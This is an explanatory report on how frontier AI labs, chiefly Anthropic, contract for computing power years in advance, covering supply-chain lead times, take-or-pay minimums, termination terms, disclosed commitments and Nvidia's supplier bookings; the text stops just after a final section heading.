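# Long-term compute contracts and advance capacity booking, and their effect on the AI race

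## Why AI companies buy computing power years ahead

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. It comes from accelerators, chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Engineers measure compute in chips or chip-hours, or in gigawatts of electrical power for whole sites. The Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, should draw about 1.2 gigawatts at peak, as much as 313,000 median American homes, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026).

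Frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, need more compute every year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

AI labs commit to much of their spending on computing long in advance. By November 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations running to 2045, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Labs commit early mainly because new capacity takes years to build. The firms that build it also usually need a signed customer contract before lenders will finance them.

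### From chip order to working data centre

A chip designer such as Nvidia hires a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to print its accelerator designs onto silicon wafers, which takes months. The finished processor is then packaged on a base beside stacks of fast memory, which a handful of specialist firms make in their own factories. A server maker mounts the packaged chips on boards and fits the boards into racks with networking and cooling, and a shortage of any one part delays the whole machine.

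Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to its S-1, the prospectus that US firms file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) examines the filing in detail. The figure covers all the hardware steps together. The time a given buyer waits for fabrication, packaging, memory or servers depends heavily on its place in each supplier's queue.

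Construction can go on at the same time. A data centre takes one to three years to build, according to *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026). Anthropic uses the overlap by committing to the building first and the chips later. Its software runs on four families of chip, so a building it leases today can take whichever kind is available when construction finishes.

Electricity is now the slowest step. Mercer estimates that the grid infrastructure a new data centre may need takes five to 15 years. Mills reports in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (2026) that Goldman Sachs estimates a median of roughly five years for US power plants and storage projects to go from applying for a grid connection to commercial operation, with some 2,600 gigawatts of projects waiting, more than twice the capacity now on the grid. Many of these projects will never go ahead, and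 they are not data centres, so the five-year median is more useful as evidence of congestion than as a forecast for any particular data centre.

Gillett argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty getting it to them. The insurance broker Howden puts growth in data-centre demand for power at 19% a year, compared with 2% for the grid (Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). Local opposition is another obstacle. Goldman counted 86 projects that developers had cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to such opposition.

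Some buyers burn gas on site to generate power instead of relying on the grid, but they still have to wait for turbines to be built. Anthropic plans to power some facilities this way and will pay for the fuel itself. Some of its dedicated power and data-centre arrangements commit it for 20 years, compared with five years for its equipment leases through the chip company Broadcom.

Once a site has both power and racks, the operator tests the machines and brings them into service, often in stages. Because power takes longer to arrange than hardware, a lab that orders compute 18 months ahead must rely on someone who began work on the power years earlier, or on a site that doesn't need a new grid connection.

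### The firms involved

Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators, and Broadcom supplies custom ones. Site developers, such as Fluidstack, which Anthropic uses, find land and power, construct the building and often run it afterwards. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies that own data centres around the world and rent out the capacity. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are younger companies that mainly rent out accelerators and usually finance them with debt. Banks, bond investors and funds lend money for a building or its chips largely because a tenant has promised to pay rent. In the cases covered here, that tenant is a frontier lab.

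Most of these firms have more than one role. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains the Gemini models. It also rents compute to Anthropic, owns part of the company and buys its products. Amazon and Microsoft are also suppliers, rivals, investors and customers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from what it orders. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

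Anthropic is now trying to depend less on its competitors. Under Anthropic Direct, outside partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the chips. This makes it more dependent on other firms, some with much weaker finances than Google. Anthropic cautioned in an amended S-1 that some of its suppliers rely on outside financing, and that without it capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

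### Training, experiments and serving

AI labs use computing power for experiments, training and serving. In experiments, researchers test ideas with many smaller runs and decide which ones deserve a full-size run. Training is the long run, on thousands of chips at once, that produces a model. Serving, also called inference, means answering customers' requests with the finished model, and it is the only one of the three that brings in money directly. Much of the same hardware can do all three, so a lab can move chips between research and serving as demand changes.

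Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show roughly how its spending divides between serving customers and research and development. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion and described a further $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. The $9.7 billion looks too high to be compute alone, since *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $8.945 billion as the company's entire compute and infrastructure expense for the half-year. Most likely the $9.7 billion is the whole research and development budget, including salaries.

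If all of the $2.4 billion went to compute, serving took a little over a quarter of total compute spending, leaving about $6.5 billion for research and other uses. Neither figure separates training runs from experiments.

### Ordering before demand is known

A lab has to decide how much compute to order a year or more before it knows how many customers it will have. If it orders too little, it must turn away customers, who may go to a competitor, or take chips from its researchers, which delays the next model. It can also look for extra compute at short notice, but at a higher price. In the third quarter of 2026, $5.0 billion of Anthropic's compute came from short-term commitments that cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. Compute cost Anthropic 58 cents for each dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before, according to Cape Fear Advisors' figures.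 Anthropic has acknowledged underestimating its compute needs in the past.

A lab that orders too much computing power is left with bills it lacks the revenue to pay. Anthropic must pay much of what it owes no matter how little computing power it uses. But about 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many contracts let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn pointed out.

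A lab that buys too little computing power loses profit margin, market share and research time, all of which it may win back, but a large enough surplus can put it out of business.

### How Dario Amodei sizes an order

In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within about one to three years, and that it would be worth trillions of dollars. He asked Amodei why, then, Anthropic does not buy as much compute as it can get.

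Amodei answered that he is fairly sure of the technology but much less sure of the revenue. Once the models arrive, trillions of dollars in revenue might follow in one year, or two, or conceivably five. Anthropic began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year, after growing tenfold annually. In Amodei's example, two more years of that growth would bring the rate to $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A lab that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion a year of compute starting then, and would owe $5 trillion over five years. If revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, there was "no hedge on earth" that could keep him from bankruptcy.

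The bill for computing power would be $1 trillion regardless of revenue. Revenue of $800 billion would come close to covering it. But revenue would reach only $250 billion at the end of 2027 if it grew fivefold each year, and only $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

So Amodei plans for hundreds of billions, not trillions, and accepts some risk that demand will exceed what Anthropic can serve. He had already spoken of a "real dilemma" at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending*, 2025), where he also gave a rule of thumb. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which the company thinks it has roughly a 90% chance of beating. Its profit margins on serving provide a further cushion.

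He also gave Patel a toy model of a lab's finances. The lab spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for training, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. If fewer customers come than expected, the idle chips go to research and profit falls. The lab breaks even when customers use a third of its compute. If more customers come than expected, profit rises but less compute is left for research, so on this view a very profitable year is a sign that the lab ordered too little.

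Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 loosely fit the pattern. The company took in nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on serving, compared with $3 in the toy model. But research used most of its compute, and it still made an operating loss of $693 million.

Events since February suggest that the order for 2026 was too small. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have reached only about $42 billion by mid-August. A lab that orders too little can end up paying extra for short-term compute.

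Amodei's account warrants some caution because he has an interest in looking prudent, and he used the interview to accuse unnamed rivals of making commitments "because it sounds cool". Fortune (2026) called Anthropic's plans cautious beside those of the hyperscalers, but Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was buying an amount comparable to the biggest players. Anthropic's obligations have also grown several times over since the end of 2025. His argument explains why a lab would not place the largest possible order, but it does not establish that Anthropic has ordered the right amount.

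### Race dynamics

When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute brings substantially more than $300 billion does, Patel's sharpest objection was that it does if a competitor is buying the trillion. Amodei granted some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also thinks returns diminish, since a lab that raised research from 50% to 70% of its compute would have 1.4 times as much for training but would get only a slightly better model.

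The argument depends on race dynamics, the way one lab's scale and speed change what its rivals choose to do, including how much care they take. An order that would look reckless if a lab had no rivals may look necessary once a rival has placed a bigger one. The same pressure affects safety work, because a competitor can sell a newer model while a lab spends weeks testing its own before release. Amodei admitted in the same interview that Anthropic struggles to balance safety against commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

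Anthropic's prospectus contains a plainer example. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from it that Anthropic will admit embedded outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will take the other steps in its proposals for pacing frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. On his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A lab in that position may think it wiser to slow down and still not do so, because its choice depends on what the others do.

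## What a compute contract obliges each side to do

When a lab rents compute under contract, the supplier promises to deliver working chips by certain dates and the lab promises to pay for them. The risk depends on the terms, especially what the lab owes for capacity it doesn't use and how easily it can end the contract. Companies tend to announce a total and disclose the terms only in securities filings, if at all.

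Suppliers often split a contract into a master agreement, which sets the standing rules, and order forms, which list what the customer is buying. The two companies can then add capacity without renegotiating everything. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI covers "bare metal" service, which gives the customer whole machines to run with its own software. Meta's contract with CoreWeave defines an order form as the document that specifies the services, and also treats on-demand purchases as orders. CoreWeave filed both contracts with US regulators but removed passages it regards as confidential.

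### Capacity, delivery dates and ramp

The capacity clause states how much the supplier must provide, either in chips of a named type or in megawatts of power. Over a long contract, a buyer that orders megawatts may get newer chips as they come out. A buyer that orders a particular chip knows what it will get, but may still be paying for it when better ones are on sale.

Suppliers usually deliver capacity in tranches, each with its own date. Microsoft's five-year contract with the data-centre firm IREN, worth about $9.7 billion, covers about 200 megawatts of Nvidia machines in four data centres at Childress, Texas, with delivery planned in stages during 2026. TechInformed reported that IREN had signed a $5.8 billion agreement to buy the equipment from Dell, also in stages. IREN's deliveries to Microsoft therefore depend partly on Dell's deliveries to IREN. IREN also unconditionally guaranteed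 its subsidiary's payments to Dell, so it is liable for them even if the Microsoft contract fails.

The buyer normally pays a reduced fee during the ramp, the period between the first machines and full capacity. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, are an example. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms that the two companies filed. As of June 2026, the contract price was $1.25 billion a month, with a lower fee for May and June while SpaceX brought the chips into service. By October the companies had enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month, a level Anthropic expected to reach in December.

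SpaceX's accounts show that a customer it calls Customer B paid it about $5.03 billion in the third quarter, or $1.68 billion a month. Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic, although neither company has confirmed this. The monthly figure is between the June and October prices, as one would expect partway through a ramp.

### Price

Some contracts charge by the chip-hour and others set a monthly fee for a block of machines, but either price can be converted into the other. SpaceX's June price covered about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, which works out to around $3,850 per chip per month, or $5.27 an hour if the chips run all the time. If they sit idle half the time, the lab pays the same fee and each useful hour costs $10.54.

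A price fixed for several years protects the buyer if compute becomes scarce and the supplier if it becomes plentiful. Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases in the third quarter show the value of the buyer's protection when chips are scarce. If the market rate fell by half, a lab with such a contract would still have to pay the agreed price.

The contract also requires Microsoft to pay IREN 20% of each tranche in advance, about $1.9 billion in total. Microsoft gets this back as a credit after the 24th month of service. The prepayment doesn't change the total price, but it gives IREN cash early and exposes Microsoft to a loss if IREN fails before the credit falls due.

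### Minimum commitments and shortfall payments

Many long contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that the buyer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it. The rule for a given period is

payment = the larger of M and p × q

where M is the minimum commitment, p the price of a unit of compute and q the number of units the buyer uses. If p × q comes to less than M, the buyer owes the difference as a shortfall payment, which filings often call a true-up.

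Suppose a lab promises to spend at least $10 billion on compute over a period. If it uses $12 billion of compute at the contract price, it pays $12 billion and the minimum has no effect. If it uses only $7 billion, it must also pay the remaining $3 billion, so each unit it used costs 43% more than the contract price (10 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.43). If it uses $5 billion, each unit costs twice the contract price.

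Until a lab has used the minimum it has agreed to pay for, an extra hour of computing adds nothing to its bill, because it owes the money anyway. Its average cost per hour used is still high.

How often the companies check usage against the minimum can matter as much as the size of the minimum. Under a contract with a minimum of $4 billion over two years, a lab might use $1 billion of compute in the first year and $3 billion in the second. If the companies check once at the end, the lab owes nothing extra. If they check each year against $2 billion, the lab owes an extra $1 billion for the first year and gets no refund for exceeding the minimum in the second. A growing lab would therefore much prefer a single check at the end.

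Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon have true-ups. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), these are subject to certain adjustments and exceptions, so the simple formula is an approximation. Anthropic also owes Microsoft a minimum under their contract, regardless of how much it uses.

### Late delivery

A lab that leaves chips idle normally owes the minimum, but a lab that never received the chips usually doesn't. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that the cloud companies still have to hand over the capacity before they can collect. To allow for this, one can multiply the minimum by the share of capacity that the supplier has delivered, D:

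payment = the larger of D × M and p × q

In the earlier example, suppose the full capacity is worth $10 billion at the contract price and 40% of it arrives too late to use during the period. D is then 0.6 and the minimum falls to $6 billion. A lab that needed all the capacity pays $6 billion and still lacks $4 billion worth of compute. If it can buy the rest elsewhere at a 50% higher price, it pays another $6 billion, for a total of $12 billion.

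A lab that needed only $7 billion of compute is better off when the supplier is late. It pays $6 billion under the contract and $1.5 billion for the missing $1 billion of compute, for a total of $7.5 billion. On-time delivery would have cost it $10 billion. A delay can therefore help a lab that has ordered too much, though it badly hurts one that is growing faster than it planned.

If the minimum payment doesn't shrink when the provider delivers less, the lab would pay $10 billion for $6 billion of compute, 67% above the contract price, and would still have to replace the missing compute. A lab therefore needs to know whether its minimum depends on delivery, and whether it can cancel late capacity or must take it whenever it arrives.

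Anthropic can cancel any tranche that Microsoft hasn't delivered. This could matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. It isn't clear whether any of the late capacity was meant for Anthropic. A supplier that delivers late may also offer credits or a later start date, but these seldom make up for the buyer losing a customer or releasing a model three months after a rival.

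### Termination

The customer can end the most binding contracts early only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, usually within a set time. The term for this in filings is an "uncured material breach". Anthropic can leave its Google and Amazon contracts only on this ground, so a fall in its revenue, or a cheaper offer or better chip from another supplier, would not release it.

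Some of Anthropic's other contracts end if a condition isn't met. Cape Fear Advisors found that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda lapses if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic's commitment to buy from AMD depends on conditions including price and financing. Another supplier, Nscale, has to use "best efforts" to obtain financing, which means it must try but doesn't have to succeed.

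The SpaceXAI contracts are the easiest to end. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial period, which runs to January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Cape Fear estimates that the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May.

Most of the announced $120.5 billion is therefore optional. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would still owe four to six months of fees from the start of December, depending on how the monthly fee is split between the two agreements. At $3.1 billion a month, that is $12.4 billion to $18.6 billion, or 10% to 15% of the announced total, not counting payments before December.

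SpaceX can also cancel. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote in May that the short term was "our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX later told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it could easily give the capacity to other customers, because compute was scarce, or use it for its own models. The contract therefore gives Anthropic flexibility but little security, since SpaceX could take back a large share of its rival's compute with three months' notice.

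When the two companies enlarged the deal, they also delayed the earliest exit. Under the June terms, either company could have given 90 days' notice from about August and left by early November. The October terms kept the 90-day notice period but moved the earliest date for giving notice to January.

### Assignment and resale

A lab with too much compute might want to transfer the contract to another company, which lawyers call assignment, or keep it and rent out the spare chips. Suppliers have good reasons to restrict both. A supplier that borrowed against a creditworthy customer's promise to pay doesn't want a riskier customer to take over the contract, and a cloud company doesn't want customers reselling its capacity at lower prices than it charges.

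The legal entity that signs a compute contract owes the money, and other companies in its group owe it only if they have guaranteed it or joined the contract. CoreWeave's customer under the OpenAI contract is OpenAI OpCo, LLC. Meta's agreement allows its affiliates to place orders, and an affiliate that does so accepts the same terms as if it had signed at the start. This provision makes it easier to share capacity within Meta but doesn't let Meta transfer the contract to an outside company.

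Reselling unused compute can cut a lab's loss substantially. The lab that promised $10 billion and used $7 billion has $3 billion of compute left over. If its supplier lets it rent that out at half price, it recovers $1.5 billion. Its net cost is then $8.5 billion, so each unit it keeps costs 21% more than the contract price instead of 43% more. But a lab is most likely to have spare chips when demand for AI is weak, and other labs may then be trying to get rid of theirs. SpaceX was confident it could find new customers because compute was scarce, and that shortage may not last.

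### Anthropic's contracts compared

In its amended filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported minimum commitments of $276.2 billion to the three big cloud companies. The following table combines Sean's account of that amendment with the termination terms that Zinner and Cape Fear took from the October filing.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | If Anthropic uses less | How it can end early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
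| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference | Google's uncured material breach |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays the difference | Amazon's uncured material breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic still owes the minimum | Microsoft's uncured breach, or tranche by tranche for undelivered capacity |
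| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 into 2029 | Anthropic still owes the monthly fee | 90 days' notice from either side, after January or March 2027 |
| Google and other suppliers of TPU capacity | Estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | No fixed dollar commitment | Payments depend on delivery, deployment, price and other conditions |

The figures in the second column measure different things. The cloud figures are minimums, and Anthropic will pay more if it uses more. SpaceXAI's $120.5 billion is a maximum. The TPU figure is Anthropic's estimate of what it will pay for capacity it has agreed to buy, and the company excludes this estimate from its total commitments.

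Yearly amounts give a different ranking. Sean spread each minimum evenly over its contract and got about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, or roughly $34 billion in total. The SpaceXAI contract costs about $37 billion a year at full delivery. So while it lasts, the contract Anthropic can most easily cancel is larger per year than its three firmest cloud minimums combined. The comparison is a little unfair to the cloud providers, since Anthropic's actual spending with them may be well above the minimums and may grow over time.

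Cape Fear expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX capacity first if Anthropic needs less compute. That seems right based on the contract terms alone, but Anthropic would need replacement capacity. Most of its conditional capacity arrives after September 2027, several months after SpaceX could have left the contract.

### When Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic's $900.9 billion total comes from its amendment of 10 November. EconoTimes reported how the payments divide:

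- $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026
- $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including the $70.7 billion
- substantially all of the remaining $449.3 billion from 2031 to 2045

The bill therefore rises steeply after the first year. Payments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. From 2031 to 2045 they average about $30 billion a year, because many of the service contracts will have ended while the longest leases continue. A lab that kept growing would certainly sign new contracts, which would add to these figures.

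Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. The compute commitments in the prospectus still totalled $900.9 billion on 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026).

Reports from a few weeks earlier gave very different totals because Anthropic left them blank in its first public filing on 26 October, and readers had to estimate them. Forlini's headline put planned spending at up to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz estimated commitments of roughly $800 billion. The amendment of 2 November gave an official total of $895.4 billion. Google's minimum rose between the two filings, from about $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

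Official figures can differ because they cover different sets of contracts. Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments included leases that hadn't started and deals signed after 30 September. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), that total excluded another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments under contracts with no fixed dollar amount. The TPU purchases appear to make up most of the excluded payments.

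The filing's obligations table has a narrower scope, so a reader who looked only at it would badly underestimate the bill. For its chart of the longer-term contracts, Cape Fear takes the table's figures of $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026 and $29.2 billion for 2027, or $34.4 billion over 15 months. After adding leases that haven't begun and more recent deals, Cape Fear gets about $45.8 billion for the 12 months to September 2027.

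Cape Fear's figures suggest that the total includes only the months of the SpaceXAI deal that Anthropic can't cancel. The 2 November amendment put $69.8 billion in the first year. Longer-term contracts account for about $45.8 billion of that and conditional or terminable ones for $4.3 billion, which leaves $19.7 billion. That is about what Anthropic would owe under the SpaceXAI deal up to the earliest exit dates, while a full year would cost more than $30 billion. This is an inference from rounded numbers, and the allocation in the chart may itself rest on an estimate.

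### OpenAI's changing totals

Much less is public about OpenAI's obligations. Its cancellation terms are mostly undisclosed, and information about its contracts comes largely from suppliers. CoreWeave (2025) announced an OpenAI contract worth up to $11.9 billion in March, then expansions of up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September, for a total of up to about $22.4 billion. These figures are maximums, so they don't show how much OpenAI would owe if it used none of the capacity.

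US rules require a company to publicly file even a routine contract if its business substantially depends on it. SpaceX argued in June that its agreements with Anthropic fell outside that rule, partly because either side could end them on 90 days' notice. The terms became clearer in October only because Anthropic described them as it prepared to sell shares.

OpenAI's stated plans for compute spending went from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion and then to $856 billion. A company can revise a plan without ending a contract, so these changes don't necessarily mean that OpenAI cancelled or reordered compute. The first two totals also cover different periods. The $1.4 trillion covered about eight years, or about $175 billion a year, while the $600 billion ran to 2030. If that meant the five years from 2026, it was $120 billion a year, so the yearly rate fell by only 31% while the total fell by 57%.

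Anthropic's $900.9 billion is the sum, through 2045, of signed purchase agreements and leases, some of them conditional, while OpenAI's $856 billion is a spending plan. The similar totals therefore don't show that the two labs have taken on similar obligations. OpenAI's firm commitments may be well below its plan, but outsiders can't tell how far below without knowing the minimums and termination terms.

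### How to read a headline value

The announced size of a deal can include both money that a lab must pay and money it may never spend. The amount it must pay is what it would still owe if it stopped buying today.

1. **Binding minimum.** This is what the lab would owe even if it used nothing, provided the supplier delivered. Google's $121.3 billion belongs here. For a contract with a notice period, only the payments up to the earliest possible exit count.
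2. **Cancellable part.** The lab has signed for this capacity but can leave without the supplier doing anything wrong. Most of SpaceXAI's $120.5 billion is of this kind.
3. **Conditional part.** The obligation starts only if something else happens, such as the supplier obtaining a loan or a building. The $34.9 billion of Lambda capacity is an example. The TPU purchases fit best here too, because Anthropic has agreed to buy but the sum depends on what its suppliers deliver and on what terms.
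4. **Plan.** The lab hopes or expects to spend the money but has no contract for it. A target for compute spending in 2030 belongs here, along with any part of a deal that the companies have yet to sign.

The early history of the SpaceX deal shows how much smaller the binding part of a contract can be than its total. Anthropic's announcement in May 2026 described more than 220,000 GPUs and over 300 megawatts but gave no price, length or exit terms, so no one could have told how much was binding. SpaceX's prospectus in June implied a total of roughly $44 billion to $46 billion through May 2029. But either side could leave after about six months, and six months at the full price came to $7.5 billion, so the binding part was at most about a sixth of the total.

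Anthropic's overall commitments are harder to sort because the filing groups two of the categories together. The $895.4 billion in the 2 November amendment includes $213.8 billion in commitments that a party could already terminate or that depended on conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval. Most of the remaining $681.6 billion is probably binding if suppliers deliver, though it includes building and equipment leases whose terms differ from those of a cloud contract.

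The same filing supports several totals for Anthropic's commitments, depending on which contracts are counted. Anthropic owes the three cloud companies at least $276 billion. It has about $682 billion of commitments outside the conditional and terminable group, $895 billion in all, and more than $1 trillion including estimated payments under contracts without a fixed amount. The smaller figures are better for judging what Anthropic must pay in a bad year, and the largest is better for judging how much compute it hopes to have.

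A cloud company's backlog is the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfil, so adding the labs' commitments to the clouds' backlogs would count the same money twice. For example, Sean calculated that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals about 19% of the roughly $578 billion backlog at Amazon's cloud business. Also adding what the clouds have promised to pay neoclouds, and what the neoclouds owe for chips, would increase the error, since a single payment from a lab may fund all of them.

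## Booking chips, memory, sites and power before they exist

A cloud company can promise a lab working chips in 2028 only if other firms are already arranging the memory, packaging, electricity and land. Prebooking means reserving these things before they exist, often with a deposit or a prepayment. A deposit holds a place and may or may not be refundable. A prepayment is part of the price paid early, which the supplier usually credits against later deliveries.

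Labs leave many of these bookings to others. Nvidia books the parts for its own chips, while data center developers and cloud companies often book the sites and power.

### Nvidia's orders to its suppliers

Nvidia has to order wafers, memory and packaging well before its customers pay. Its supply commitments were $390 billion in November 2026, up from $279 billion in August, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The August figure had risen from $119 billion. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, attributed that increase mainly to memory supply for the next several years, according to Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27*.

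Some accounts give a larger total. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives $540 billion, which includes about $150 billion in Nvidia's commitments to its customers. Those commitments don't reserve any parts.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October, so the goods it sold cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, the $390 billion in commitments would last more than three years. They will run out sooner if Nvidia keeps growing. In August it forecast growth of about 70% for the fiscal year ending in January 2028, and in November it raised its forecast for that year, as Shilov reported.

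Who loses money on a dropped order depends on how firm the order is. Nvidia has told investors in its annual reports that some supply agreements let it cancel, reschedule or adjust before it places firm orders. If it cancels at that stage, the supplier has to find another customer. Nvidia has also said that it places orders it can't cancel and pays premiums and deposits to secure supply, and it bears the loss if it drops one of those firm orders.

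In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 stock and for parts it had promised to buy. Its purchase commitments are now much larger, so losing a similar share of its customers would cost it far more.

### Memory

Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an accelerator's processor. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원* (정, 2026), published by the South Korean news agency Yonhap, reported that Nvidia's $279 billion in supply commitments came mainly from long-term contracts with all three companies.

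In a typical long-term agreement, the buyer promises to buy a certain volume over several years and may pay part of the price in advance. The memory maker can use the money to build a production line, and the buyer gets a claim on the line's output. Nvidia seems to prepay only a small part of what it orders. An anonymous web page, *Wiki/Primary documents*, cites Nvidia's quarterly report for October 2025 as listing $3.5 billion of prepaid supply and capacity agreements. The source is weak and the figure is old, but even if prepayments have grown tenfold since, they would be less than a tenth of $390 billion.

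A prepayment alone may not keep a buyer in a contract. Suppose a buyer agrees to take $10 billion of memory over three years and prepays 20%, which the supplier credits evenly against deliveries. Halfway through, the market price falls by half. The buyer still has $5 billion of memory to take, of which it has prepaid $1 billion, so staying in the contract costs another $4 billion. The same memory costs $2.5 billion on the open market, so the buyer saves $1.5 billion by leaving and forfeiting the rest of its prepayment, unless the contract also makes it pay for memory it doesn't take. A memory maker that is about to build a factory therefore has good reason to want a minimum purchase commitment as well as a prepayment.

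Prices have so far risen instead. In August, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and expected further rises. She forecast that Nvidia's gross margin would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the quarter ending in January. On that quarter's expected revenue of $130 billion, the drop would reduce gross profit by about $4.6 billion. Nvidia's contracts therefore seem to secure quantity better than price. Its customers will share the cost, because Nvidia's own price increases take effect at the start of its next fiscal year.

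### Packaging

TSMC joins the processor to its memory in a process called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The substrate is the base that connects the finished package to the circuit board.

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced agreements to expand packaging and substrate capacity. The packaging firms Amkor and SPIL will add capacity alongside TSMC. Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Kinsus expects production to begin in the second half of 2027 and is aiming for the full increase in the third quarter of 2028, nearly two years after the announcement.

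"Dedicated" capacity gives a buyer more security than a place in a queue, because another chip designer can't get it by offering more money. It also ties the supplier to one customer. If Nvidia's sales disappointed, Kinsus would have to find other buyers for the output of a much larger factory, and its loss would depend on how much Nvidia had promised to buy regardless of sales.

### Power and sites

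Turbine makers sell places in their production schedules. A customer typically pays a reservation fee to hold a slot while it arranges permits and finance, then signs a firm order and pays in stages. If the customer backs out early, it usually loses the fee and the manufacturer sells the slot to someone else. The manufacturer can benefit from this when turbines are scarce, because the next customer may pay more.

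A grid connection is harder to transfer. The developer applies for a connection at a particular site, pays for engineering studies and waits. If it abandons the site, it generally can't use its place in the queue for another one. Applying was cheap for many years, which partly explains why the queue in the United States grew so long. Under reforms that federal regulators adopted in 2023, grid operators demand larger deposits from proposed power plants and charge them penalties for late withdrawals. Utilities set separate terms for large customers such as data centres.

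Whoever controls a site with power can decide whose chips go into it, so chip suppliers have begun to book sites too. In August Nvidia said it had secured land, power and building shells at the Portsmouth campus, near Piketon, Ohio, through SoftBank's energy business. The first stage should support 4.25 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million GPUs in each generation of hardware. OpenAI will use the capacity, but the site will host only Nvidia's chips.

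Nvidia estimates that it could earn $40 billion in revenue from each gigawatt of its latest systems, Vera Rubin. At that rate, it could earn $170 billion each time OpenAI fills the first stage of the campus with new machines. Nvidia expects the site to last 20 years and use several generations of chips. If OpenAI wanted less capacity than planned, Nvidia might have to find another user for the site. Kress argued that the risk is limited because other customers could use the same equipment.

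### Who gets scarce supply

Suppliers can share out what they have in several ways, and each favours a different kind of buyer.

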